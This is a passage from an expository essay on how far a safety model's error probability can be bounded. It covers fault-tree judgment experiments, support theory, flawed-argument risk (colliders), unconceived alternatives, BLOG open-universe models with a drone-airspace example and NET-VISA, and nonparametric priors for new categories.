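Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people judge that branch. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw the full tree, with six named causes and "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. The same researchers describe the results in a later chapter,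 *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

If people noticed what was missing, the share of the removed branches should have moved to "other". Mostly it didn't. The researchers later repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average:

| Group | Causes removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" after removal | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
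| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. But the mechanics still gave "other" only half of what they should have.

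A second study gave the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. This may be worse for a safety analyst, because an incomplete list of causes lowers the estimate of total risk as well as dividing that risk wrongly among the causes.

The last column comes from people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that the judgments are inconsistent but not how far any of them is from the truth. Even the 7.8% may be too low, because the full tree might also omit causes.

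Psychologists have disagreed about the reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same incomplete transfer to "all other" and tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, assign them to a remaining branch, or trust that the researcher left out nothing important.

### Support theory

A broader explanation came from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. Ordinary probability theory gives a probability to an event, however someone describes it. Support theory is about human judgment, and it attaches the judged probability to the description. Each description has some degree of support, s, which measures how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

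s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The theory's main assumption is that a vague description usually has less support than a list of what it includes. Suppose "a flat battery" has support 3 and "something else" has support 2, so the judged probability of a flat battery is 60%. If someone spells out "something else" as an empty tank, a broken starter and a thief, with supports of 2, 2 and 1, that probability falls to 37.5%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the car.

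Unpacking a description in this way can remind people of causes they had forgotten or make causes they already knew about more vivid. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found signs of both in doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and on average gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% on the shorter list and 16% on the longer one.

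They also described a man with a heart attack to 52 specialists, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death later within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The four average probabilities added up to 164%. Forgetting can't explain this result, because no doctor forgets that a patient might live for between one and ten years. It is more likely that the specialists gave too much attention to whichever outcome the question named.

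The excess disappeared when there were only two options. Some medical students put the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and others put his chance of dying there at 21%. So if an operator asks some engineers how likely her model is to be right and others how likely it is to be wrong, the answers may well add up to 100%. That would not be evidence that e is large enough, because both answers can change as soon as someone spells out the ways in which the model could be wrong.

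Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing the specific possibilities in a broad category before judging how probable it is. This is good advice for a doctor, who can look up the diseases. An engineer can do the same for sensor faults and software bugs, but not for a cause that nobody has thought of.

People can also be overconfident when they assign very small probabilities. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right 90% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. An expert's judgment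 alone is therefore poor support for an ε of one in a billion.

### Flawed arguments

Instead of asking experts how sure they are, one can look at how often arguments like theirs turn out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What the scientists have really calculated is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

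P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Here P(¬A), the probability of a flaw in the argument, corresponds to e above, and P(X | ¬A) corresponds to h. Ord and colleagues suppose for illustration that each is one in a thousand. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than bad luck.

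One estimate of the chance of a flaw starts with retractions of scientific papers. In a large biomedical database, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. But these figures are from 2008 or earlier, and biomedical papers aren't much like formal proofs about aircraft.

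Ord and colleagues therefore divide the probability of a sound argument into three factors:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newtonian mechanics can be adequate even though it is false. For calculation errors, they cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. They guess that risk analysts make a mistake in perhaps one simple calculation in a thousand.

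A computer-checked proof removes most of the doubt about C. It leaves the other two factors as they were. Ord and colleagues have an example of a failure in each:

- In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.
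- In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which physicists hadn't yet discovered.

The bomb's designers could have included lithium-7's reaction in their model, but Kelvin had no way to include radioactivity in his, and no review by his colleagues would have found the gap.

### The collider case

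Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without disaster, and from this they calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

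The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet that had escaped. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | ¬A) need not be close to 1.

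People feared that the Large Hadron Collider in Europe would make dangerous black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any such black holes would be harmless. Black holes made there should decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have caused the feared harm. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

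Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument protects against a failure of the one before, but they didn't think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people are at risk, P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for so low a figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, though physicists had published no number. With a figure that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

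Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their argument may be flawed, but even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

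Using several independent arguments, as in the black hole case, may reduce e. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, both are flawed only one time in a million. But it is hard to find arguments whose flaws are unrelated. Two verifiers that work from the same world model share all its omissions. Slovic and colleagues mention a comparable case at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

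### Theories nobody has thought of

Kelvin's mistake fits a pattern that the philosopher Kyle Stanford described in 2006. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. Stanford collected cases in which scientists felt sure they had considered all the plausible rivals, but later scientists came to prefer a theory that the earlier ones had never thought of. He concluded that our best fundamental theories probably have equally plausible rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

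In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Samuel Ruhmkorff argues that if the catch-all probably contains a theory at least as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all should be at least as probable as the best available theory. If both have a probability of 30% and other known theories share the remaining 40%, the best theory rises only to 50% even after experiments rule out all those others. Finding one of the missing theories doesn't help either, since there may be more, and the discovery might even be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability.

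Putting this into the safety bound would make e at least one half. But an aircraft model needs only an adequate theory, not a true fundamental one. Stanford himself advises confidence in the observable consequences of theories he doesn't believe. A mistaken theory of gravity would probably not make a drone miss its landing pad. Ruhmkorff, though, thinks it is hard to tell which conclusions are safe in this way. If people are bad at noticing overlooked possibilities, they will also be bad at recognising the fields where possibilities get overlooked.

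Ruhmkorff also disputes Stanford's inference. He argues that the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible rivals when they exist, not that any exist now. Better evidence might come after a long period in which theories stay stable despite vigorous attempts to replace them, but today's scientists probably won't live to see it. Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that, until then, scientists may reasonably be optimistic or pessimistic, within a broad range. That may be a sensible rule for scientists, but it means two auditors could reasonably choose very different values of e for the same model.

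In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom thinks the argument is stronger when it doesn't extrapolate from the past. He holds that anyone who calls a theory highly probable should explain why its probability wouldn't fall sharply if all the unconceived rivals became known. Wesley Salmon called the question of the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", since answering it would mean predicting the future of science. Salmon settled for comparing known theories, but Rowbottom replies that a theory can beat all its known rivals and still be far from the truth.

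He adds that the evidence itself may depend on concepts nobody has yet. In his example, archaeologists in 1850 find ancient murals full of ducks and conclude that the bird was sacred. In their world, rabbits died out long ago and nobody knows they existed. Then someone digs up a preserved rabbit, and people see that the murals fit rabbits just as well. The same problem arises with the drone and the balloon. The drone's log may record a hundred false alarms, and an engineer who uses that log to estimate how often the model fails will count none of them as failures.

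### When nobody can find a rival

Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger are more hopeful in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They argue that if scientists have searched hard for a rival theory and found none, this can be evidence for the theory they have.

Their proof treats the number of suitable rivals as unknown. A failed search is more likely if there are few rivals, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be adequate. A failed search should therefore raise the theory's probability, unless people were already certain how many rivals there were. They recognise that the search might also fail because the problem is too difficult for scientists to find the rivals that exist. This can weaken the effect, but under their assumptions it doesn't remove it.

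How much a failed search for rivals supports a theory depends on how often searchers miss rivals that exist. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory has suitable rivals, and that the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10% chance if there are some. Its probability of being adequate then starts at 50%. If searchers would miss existing rivals 20% of the time, a failed search raises that probability to 77%. If they would miss them 90% of the time, it rises only to 52%. Stanford's cases are evidence about this miss rate. Even on Ruhmkorff's reading, they suggest that scientists often miss existing rivals, so a failed search supports the theory only weakly.

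The drone case is much more demanding. Starting from even odds, a search that finds nothing would lower the probability of an overlooked rival to one in a billion only if the searchers would miss an existing rival about once in a billion times. Nobody has a record of searches long enough to show such a low miss rate.

### A number fit for a proof

A proof would need an upper limit on e that follows from assumptions someone can state and check. Testing comes closest, because its limit follows from the count and the assumption that later conditions will resemble the test. Expert judgment depends too much on how one describes the alternatives. Retraction rates are a good reason to distrust a claimed risk of one in a billion, but they don't show that a particular model's error rate is below one in a thousand. The arguments from the history of science are still less precise, and the no-alternatives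 argument shows which way a probability changes but not by how much.

A verifier might avoid estimating e by requiring that an action be safe under the most cautious theory that is still plausible, but the model must already contain that theory. Otherwise e remains an assumption. Engineers can still report e separately from p, so that an operator who sees a p of one in a billion also sees that e is a guess of one in a thousand.

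## Probability languages in which the number of objects is unknown

An open-universe model assigns a probability to each possible world, and these worlds differ in which objects exist and how many. It can therefore represent a third aircraft, whereas a catch-all can fit the aircraft's radar blips but doesn't represent the aircraft itself.

In *BLOG* (2005), Milch, Marthi and colleagues introduced a language for writing such models. The name is short for Bayesian logic.

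### The statements of a BLOG model

A BLOG model describes a random process that builds a possible world step by step. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) begins with an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, some blue and some green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, but gets the colour wrong one time in five.

The model starts with type declarations, which name the kinds of object there can be: colours, balls and draws. Function declarations then list what can be true of them. Each ball has a true colour, and each draw has a ball and an observed colour. Another statement guarantees that certain objects exist in every world, here the two colours and four draws. The balls can't go on that list because nobody knows how many there are, so a number statement adds them:

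#Ball ~ Poisson(6)

The sign ~ means that the random value on the left has the distribution on the right. A Poisson distribution with mean μ gives each whole number k the probability e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, so any number of balls is possible, though 60 are far less likely than six. Each random function has one dependency statement, which gives the distribution of its values. A ball is equally likely to be blue or green, a draw is equally likely to pick each existing ball, and the observed colour is right 80% of the time.

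The balls carry no labels, so two draws may have produced the same ball. With Milch's numbers, the probability that they did is about 21% before anyone looks at the colours. It rises to 26% if both draws look blue and falls to 14% if one looks blue and the other green. A radar operator has the same problem with two blips that may come from one aircraft or two.

### Five rules and 317,680,374 worlds

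Russell extends the burglar alarm example to a district where nobody knows how many houses there are, or how many geological fault regions they stand in. Apart from declarations, the whole model is:

```
#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3)
#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4)
Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002)
Burglary(h) ~ Bernoulli(0.003)
Alarm(h) ~ AlarmTable(Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)), Burglary(h))
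```

There are one to three regions, each with zero to four houses, and all the numbers in each range are equally likely. Bernoulli(0.002) means "true with probability 0.002". The alarm table holds the same four probabilities as before.

These five rules generate 317,680,374 worlds with a probability above zero. Each house either has a burglary or doesn't, and its alarm either sounds or doesn't, which makes four combinations. A region with n houses therefore has 4ⁿ combinations, and adding these up for zero to four houses gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341. The region also has an earthquake or not, so the total for one region is 682. With up to three regions, the number of worlds is

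682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374.

To get the probability of one world, one follows the process and multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Russell gives this example:

| Step | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 2 | 1/3 |
| Earthquake in region 1 | No | 0.998 |
| Earthquake in region 2 | No | 0.998 |
| Houses in region 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Houses in region 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Burglary at the house in region 1 | No | 0.997 |
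| Burglary at the house in region 2 | Yes | 0.003 |

The product is 0.0000397. Russell's list stops before the alarms, so this is the total probability of four worlds that differ only in which alarms sound. If the burgled house's alarm sounds (0.8) and the other stays silent (0.99), the probability of the complete world is 0.0000315, or about one in 32,000.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a world only if exactly one sequence of steps leads to it. Suppose a world contained two regions and two houses but no record of which house stood where. The process could have put one house in each region, both in the first or both in the second. One would have to add up the probabilities of all these sequences, which soon becomes infeasible in a larger model.

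BLOG avoids this with origin functions such as FaultRegion, which maps each house to the region for which the number statement generated it. The origin is part of the object, so a house is "the third house of the second region" rather than just "house 3". The three ways of placing two houses then give three different worlds, each produced by a single sequence.

### When a model defines one distribution

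Milch and colleagues state that a BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution over its possible worlds if its dependencies meet certain conditions. No value may depend on itself, directly or through other values, and every chain of dependencies must have a beginning. For example, an aircraft's position at each second may depend on its position a second earlier, as long as there is a first second. Russell notes that no algorithm can decide for every model whether it meets the conditions, but that simple checks on the form of the rules can confirm that some models do.

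The guarantee matters because other ways of combining logic with probability can go wrong when the number of objects changes. Markov logic networks attach a weight to each logical sentence, making worlds that satisfy high-weight sentences more probable. Russell points out that weights learned with one number of objects don't carry over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a prediction by any amount. BLOG avoids this problem because it has separate rules for which objects exist and what they are like.

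Milch's proofs covered only discrete values, such as colours and whole numbers. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (Wu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) extended the theorem to continuous values and to mixtures of the two. In one of its examples, six radars produce such mixtures. Each measures the distance to an aircraft, but if the aircraft is out of range, the radar almost always reports exactly its maximum range. A reading of exactly that value is strong evidence that the aircraft is out of range. The usual algorithm failed to account for this because it compared the probability of an exact value with a probability density, as if they were the same sort of number, and it converged on the wrong positions. A corrected algorithm found the right ones.

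The theorem guarantees that the model has one correct answer, but not that the software will find it. A safety case that relies on a BLOG model needs evidence for both.

### Three blips and an unlisted aircraft

The drone's airspace needs only a few lines. This version covers a small patch of sky near the drone, away from the listed aircraft A and B:

```
type Aircraft; type Blip;
origin Aircraft Source(Blip);
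origin NaturalNum Sweep(Blip);
#Aircraft ~ Poisson(0.01)
#Blip(Source = a, Sweep = t) ~ Bernoulli(0.9)
#Blip(Sweep = t) ~ Poisson(0.05)
```

On average, the patch contains one unlisted aircraft in a hundred such situations. Each aircraft produces a blip on 90% of radar sweeps, and the last line adds false alarms, which are blips with no source. For simplicity, any aircraft in the patch stays there during the sweeps. Milch's full radar model also gives each aircraft a position and velocity at every time step, and each blip a measured position.

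Suppose a sweep shows exactly one blip. If there is no aircraft in the patch, the blip must be a false alarm, which has a probability proportional to 0.05. If there is one aircraft, either it produced the blip and there was no false alarm, or the radar missed it and there was one false alarm. Together these have a probability proportional to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. The constant of proportionality is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and each such sweep multiplies the odds of one aircraft against none by about 18. Two or more aircraft are so unlikely here that they hardly affect the result.

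| Radar data so far | Probability of at least one unlisted aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One empty sweep | 0.1% |
| One sweep with one blip | 15% |
| Two sweeps with one blip each | 77% |
| Three sweeps with one blip each | 98% |

In a closed universe, the last row would be zero. Three such sweeps in a row would happen by chance only about once in 9,300 times, but under the closed model all three blips would still have to be false alarms.

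The open model's result depends on the assumed number of unlisted aircraft. If they were a hundred times rarer, the probability of an unlisted aircraft after three blips would be 37% instead of 98%, and a fourth blip would raise it to 91%. Enough data will outweigh a bad guess about the number of aircraft, but a drone may have to act after only a few sweeps.

The safety specification also improves, because "every aircraft" now means every aircraft in the world in question, listed or not. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) explains that one cannot ask about a particular unknown object, since the same label may refer to different objects in different worlds. The drone's operator can still ask whether any aircraft is within 150 metres, which is what the operator needs to know.

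### Listening for nuclear tests

The most impressive application in Russell's article is NET-VISA, a system for detecting nuclear tests. The CTBTO, which monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, runs a worldwide network of sensors and has to work out from their signals which earthquakes and explosions have taken place, but 90% of the signals are false alarms.

NET-VISA's model has the same structure as the airspace model, with seismic events in place of aircraft and detections at the stations in place of blips. In Russell's simplified version, the number of events in a period has a Poisson distribution, and each event is natural with probability 0.999. Natural events can be up to 700 kilometres deep and tend to occur where earthquakes have occurred before, while man-made events are at the surface and equally likely anywhere on Earth.

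Each station detects each kind of seismic wave from an event with a probability that depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The arrival time is the time of the event plus the travel time and a random error. Each station also has its own rate of false alarms. Given all the detections, the software looks for the most probable history of events.

Of the 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, the automated bulletin then in use missed 27.4%, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%. Comparisons with dense regional networks showed that NET-VISA also found up to 50% more real events than the final bulletins of the CTBTO's own analysts. Russell gives no matching figure for NET-VISA's false alarms. NET-VISA's location estimate for North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 was 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance. A draft of Russell's article says that the CTBTO had recommended NET-VISA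 to its member states. By the time the article came out in 2015, the organisation had announced that it would deploy the system as soon as possible.

I think this is good evidence that open-universe models work on a hard, high-stakes problem. But the new events NET-VISA infers are of a kind seismologists already understood very well. The simplified version of the model has no term for "nuclear". A nuclear test and a large quarry blast are both non-natural surface events, so someone else has to tell them apart.

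### Sampling partial worlds

A computer can't list the worlds of most open-universe models and add up their probabilities. Even a single world can be infinite, since a radar model may give every aircraft a position at every future time step. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the worlds. The software starts from a world that fits the evidence and proposes a small change, such as adding an aircraft. It accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours more probable worlds. In the long run, it visits each world in proportion to its probability, so the share of visits to worlds with a third aircraft approaches the probability that there is one.

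Milch and Russell (2012), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, sample partial worlds to avoid constructing infinite ones. A partial world specifies only the values that the evidence and the question depend on, so it can leave out positions after the last radar sweep if the question isn't about them. The paper proves that the estimated probabilities converge to the correct ones if the partial worlds don't overlap, together cover every world that fits the evidence, and each determine the answer to the question.

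The test problem was to work out which citations in a set of research papers refer to the same publication. If a world contains 1,000 publications and only 200 are cited, the software can ignore the titles of the other 800. It also doesn't matter whether a cited publication is number 7 or number 512, so the software uses unnumbered placeholders. It then multiplies the probability of one assignment of numbers to the placeholders by the number of possible assignments, which is n!/(n − m)! for m placeholders and n publications.

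This generality makes the BLOG engine slower. On a set of 349 citations, it took 70 seconds for 10,000 steps, while a program written specially for the task took 14 seconds. Both were about 95% accurate. Even with the BLOG engine, a person had to write the part that proposes changes for this problem.

Without such help, it can be far slower. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, explain that BLOG's default method proposes a new value for a variable using only what that variable depends on. It might propose a new position for an aircraft without using the positions of the blips, and most such proposals fail. Gibbs sampling, an older method, does use the blips, but it has difficulty when changing one value changes which other variables exist. Only helicopters have a rotor length, for example, so a sampler that tries to turn an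 aeroplane into a helicopter has no rotor length to use. Arora and colleagues first remove the variables that may not exist under the other type, then build a complete candidate for each type and choose between the candidates according to their probabilities. This was much faster on several test problems.

In 2015 Russell still considered general-purpose inference too slow for most real applications, and NET-VISA uses its own special algorithm. A safety case also has the problem that the guarantee only holds in the long run, and every actual run is finite. If a collision has a probability of one in a billion, a walk of 10,000 steps will almost certainly never visit a world that contains one, in which case the estimate will be zero.

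### Bounds instead of samples

In *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, the user supplies rules and limits on probabilities rather than a single distribution, and the method derives bounds that hold for every distribution consistent with them. This fits the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, which return a set of distributions when the modellers are unsure of the probabilities.

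In the paper's example, one rule gives any two people in a love triangle at least a 75% chance of being at war with each other. Another puts everyone else in the universe in a love triangle with Antony and Cleopatra. It follows that Antony has at least a 75% chance of war with each of these people, even if there are infinitely many. No rule involves more than three people at once, so the proof needs only three generic names to stand for all of them.

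To prove a bound, the method assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. It combines the given rules with squared expressions, and under that assumption the average of the combination can't be negative. If the combination adds up to −1, the assumption is false. When the number of variables per rule and the limit on the powers in these expressions are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of named objects, rules and predicates per rule. Unlike a random walk, the method produces a proof that an auditor can check.

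Nobody knows in advance how high the powers must go for a given question, and the method is no longer fast if they have to grow with the problem. The method also can't express that two events are independent, which the airspace example assumed when it multiplied the odds by 18 for each sweep. If false alarms may be correlated in any way, the probability of an unlisted aircraft after three blips could be anything from 11% to 100%. This is a much weaker conclusion than 98%, but it is better justified if the radar keeps picking up the same tall building.

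### Updating instead of recomputing

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that makes random choices, and one can treat each possible run as a possible world. In *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026) speed up sampling by recomputing only what each proposed change in the random walk affects. In one of their examples, a program sorts data points into an unknown number of clusters. Moving one point to another cluster used to require a pass through all the data, but with their method the time a move takes does not depend on the number of points.

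If clusters have consecutive numbers, deleting one forces the program to renumber others, so Zaiser and colleagues give each cluster a unique name. They also keep objects in unordered collections, so several runs can produce the same world, a problem that BLOG's origins prevent. They correct for this by counting the possible orders (six for three objects).

They compared their prototype with Gen, a leading system of the same kind, and found that as the data increased, the prototype's running time grew at the same rate as Gen's or more slowly. They also found that a bug in how Gen handles updates led to a wrong answer on a simple model, with no warning to the user. Their system calculates probabilities in one stage and speeds up the calculation in another, and they prove each stage correct separately. These proofs address the worry that the method computes the wrong distribution, but the prototype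 can still have bugs.

### New objects of old kinds

All these systems leave open which objects exist but fix which types of object can exist. Milch requires every object in a possible world to be either guaranteed to exist or generated by a number statement, which can only add objects of a declared type.

The drone's model can therefore represent the third aircraft but not the balloon. It can attribute the balloon's blips only to an aircraft or to nothing. If the balloon stays in the patch for three sweeps, the model will assign a 98% probability to an unlisted aircraft being there. The drone will then keep its distance, which is the right response, but if the model includes motion, it will predict the balloon's path as if the balloon had an engine and a pilot.

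Russell mentions a famous success of this kind of inference, the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers worked out from the motion of Uranus that another planet must be pulling on it. When Mercury's orbit also didn't fit the calculations, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. The error was in Newton's law of gravity, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit without a new planet. A model that can add objects but can't change its laws will tend to account for errors in those laws by adding objects that don't exist.

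The pedestrian is also still missing from the model. A modeller could easily declare a type for pedestrians, a number statement and a function for injuries, but only after thinking of pedestrians.

A program might instead add the missing types and functions itself. Russell calls learning new predicates and functions "more difficult" than learning the numbers in a model, and wrote in 2015 that little was known about how to make it computationally feasible. The faster methods of 2025 and 2026 don't change this, because neither changes the vocabulary it is given. One starts from a list of rules and the other from a finished program. The main progress on learning new concepts has come from priors over programs, which build new concepts from existing ones.

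## Priors that allow endlessly many categories

A nonparametric prior sets no limit on the number of categories, so unlike an open-universe model it always allows for a new kind of object, such as the balloon. The modeller then has to decide how probable a new kind is. Statisticians call this the species problem, after the biologist who has caught 1,000 insects and wonders whether the next one will belong to a species she hasn't caught before.

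### De Morgan's extra category

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had solved a simpler problem, in which the list of kinds is complete. Suppose there are t kinds, and nⱼ of the n observations so far were of kind j. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next observation a probability of (nⱼ + 1)/(n + t) of being of kind j. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a new kind. In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added 1 to the denominator:

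P(kind j) = (nⱼ + 1) / (n + t + 1).

This leaves a probability of 1/(n + t + 1) that the next sighting is of a new kind, where n is the number of sightings so far and t is the number of known kinds. For example, a drone with categories for aeroplanes and helicopters would give a new kind a probability of 1% after 97 sightings.

De Morgan didn't justify his rule, but Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992) does, and it starts by showing that the rule is consistent. An urn holds one black ball and one ball in each of t colours. Each drawn ball goes back with one extra ball, which has the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and an entirely new colour if it was black. After n draws, the urn holds n + t + 1 balls, and only one of them is black, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/(n + t + 1), as in De Morgan's rule.

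It is harder to explain what such a probability is about. Nobody can give a probability to "the third object is a balloon" before thinking of balloons. But anyone can give one to "the third object is of the same kind as the first", which requires no names. Zabell therefore assigns probabilities to partitions, the possible ways of sorting the observations into groups of the same kind. He assumes that a partition's probability depends only on the sizes of its groups, not on which observations are in them. Mathematicians call such partitions exchangeable. For four sightings, with no kinds on the list at the start, De Morgan's rule gives these probabilities:

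| Pattern | Ways it can happen | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four of one kind | 1 | 25% |
| Three of one kind, one of another | 4 | 33.3% |
| Two of one kind, two of another | 3 | 12.5% |
| Two of one kind, two odd ones out | 6 | 25% |
| Four different kinds | 1 | 4.2% |

In 1978 the mathematician John Kingman proved that someone with beliefs of this sort thinks as if the most common kind had some unknown frequency, the second most common another, and so on, perhaps with a remainder of kinds that each appear only once. She can have opinions about these frequencies without knowing what any of the kinds are. Kingman also took a standard prior for a fixed number of kinds and let that number grow without limit. De Morgan's rule follows from the result, and Zabell concludes that the rule isn't arbitrary. However, the argument establishes only the form of the rule. The black ball could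 have any weight a, which would make the chance of a new kind a/(n + t + a), and the mathematics doesn't single out a = 1.

### The Chinese restaurant

The same rule is at the centre of the Dirichlet process, the best-known nonparametric prior. Statisticians usually explain it with a Chinese restaurant that has endlessly many tables. The customers are observations and the tables are categories. When n customers are already seated, the next one joins a table of nⱼ people with probability nⱼ/(a + n) and starts a new table with probability

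a / (a + n).

With a = 1, the chance that the 1,000th customer starts a new table is 0.001. The expected number of tables after 1,000 customers is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. A million customers would occupy only about 14 tables on average, so new categories soon become very rare, although they never run out.

The chance of a new category depends on the number of past sightings, n, but not on what was seen. After 999 sightings, the next object belongs to a new category with probability 0.001, whether the sightings were all aeroplanes or were of 300 different kinds of object. Most people would expect a new category to be more likely in the second case.

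The Pitman-Yor process corrects this with a second number, d, between 0 and 1. If k kinds have appeared so far, the chance of a new one is

(a + dk) / (a + n),

and a kind seen nⱼ times has probability (nⱼ − d)/(a + n). *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* describes it with an urn in which the black ball gains weight d every time someone draws it, so each new kind makes further new kinds more likely. With d = 0, it is the Dirichlet process again. The choice makes a large difference:

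| Prior | Average chance of a new kind after 999 observations | Kinds expected in 1,000 | Kinds expected in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, a = 1 | 0.1% | 7.5 | 14 |
| Dirichlet, a = 10 | 1.0% | 47 | 116 |
| Pitman-Yor, a = 1, d = 0.5 | 3.6% | 69 | about 2,250 |

Both processes also satisfy the ratio rule from the debate about catch-alls, under which the kinds already seen keep their relative probabilities when a new kind turns up. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* proves this and shows that other exchangeable rules can violate the ratio rule. It also shows how to work out a and d from the bets a person would accept. The two numbers then have a clear meaning as a description of that person's beliefs, but an auditor may not share those beliefs.

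### Categories that nobody has labelled

In the species problem, the biologist can see which species she has caught, but the drone's radar gives only measurements. The software therefore has to work out which objects are of the same kind and how many kinds there are. The usual tool is a mixture model, in which each category has its own distribution of measurements. With a Dirichlet or Pitman-Yor prior, the software can add categories as the data seem to require them.

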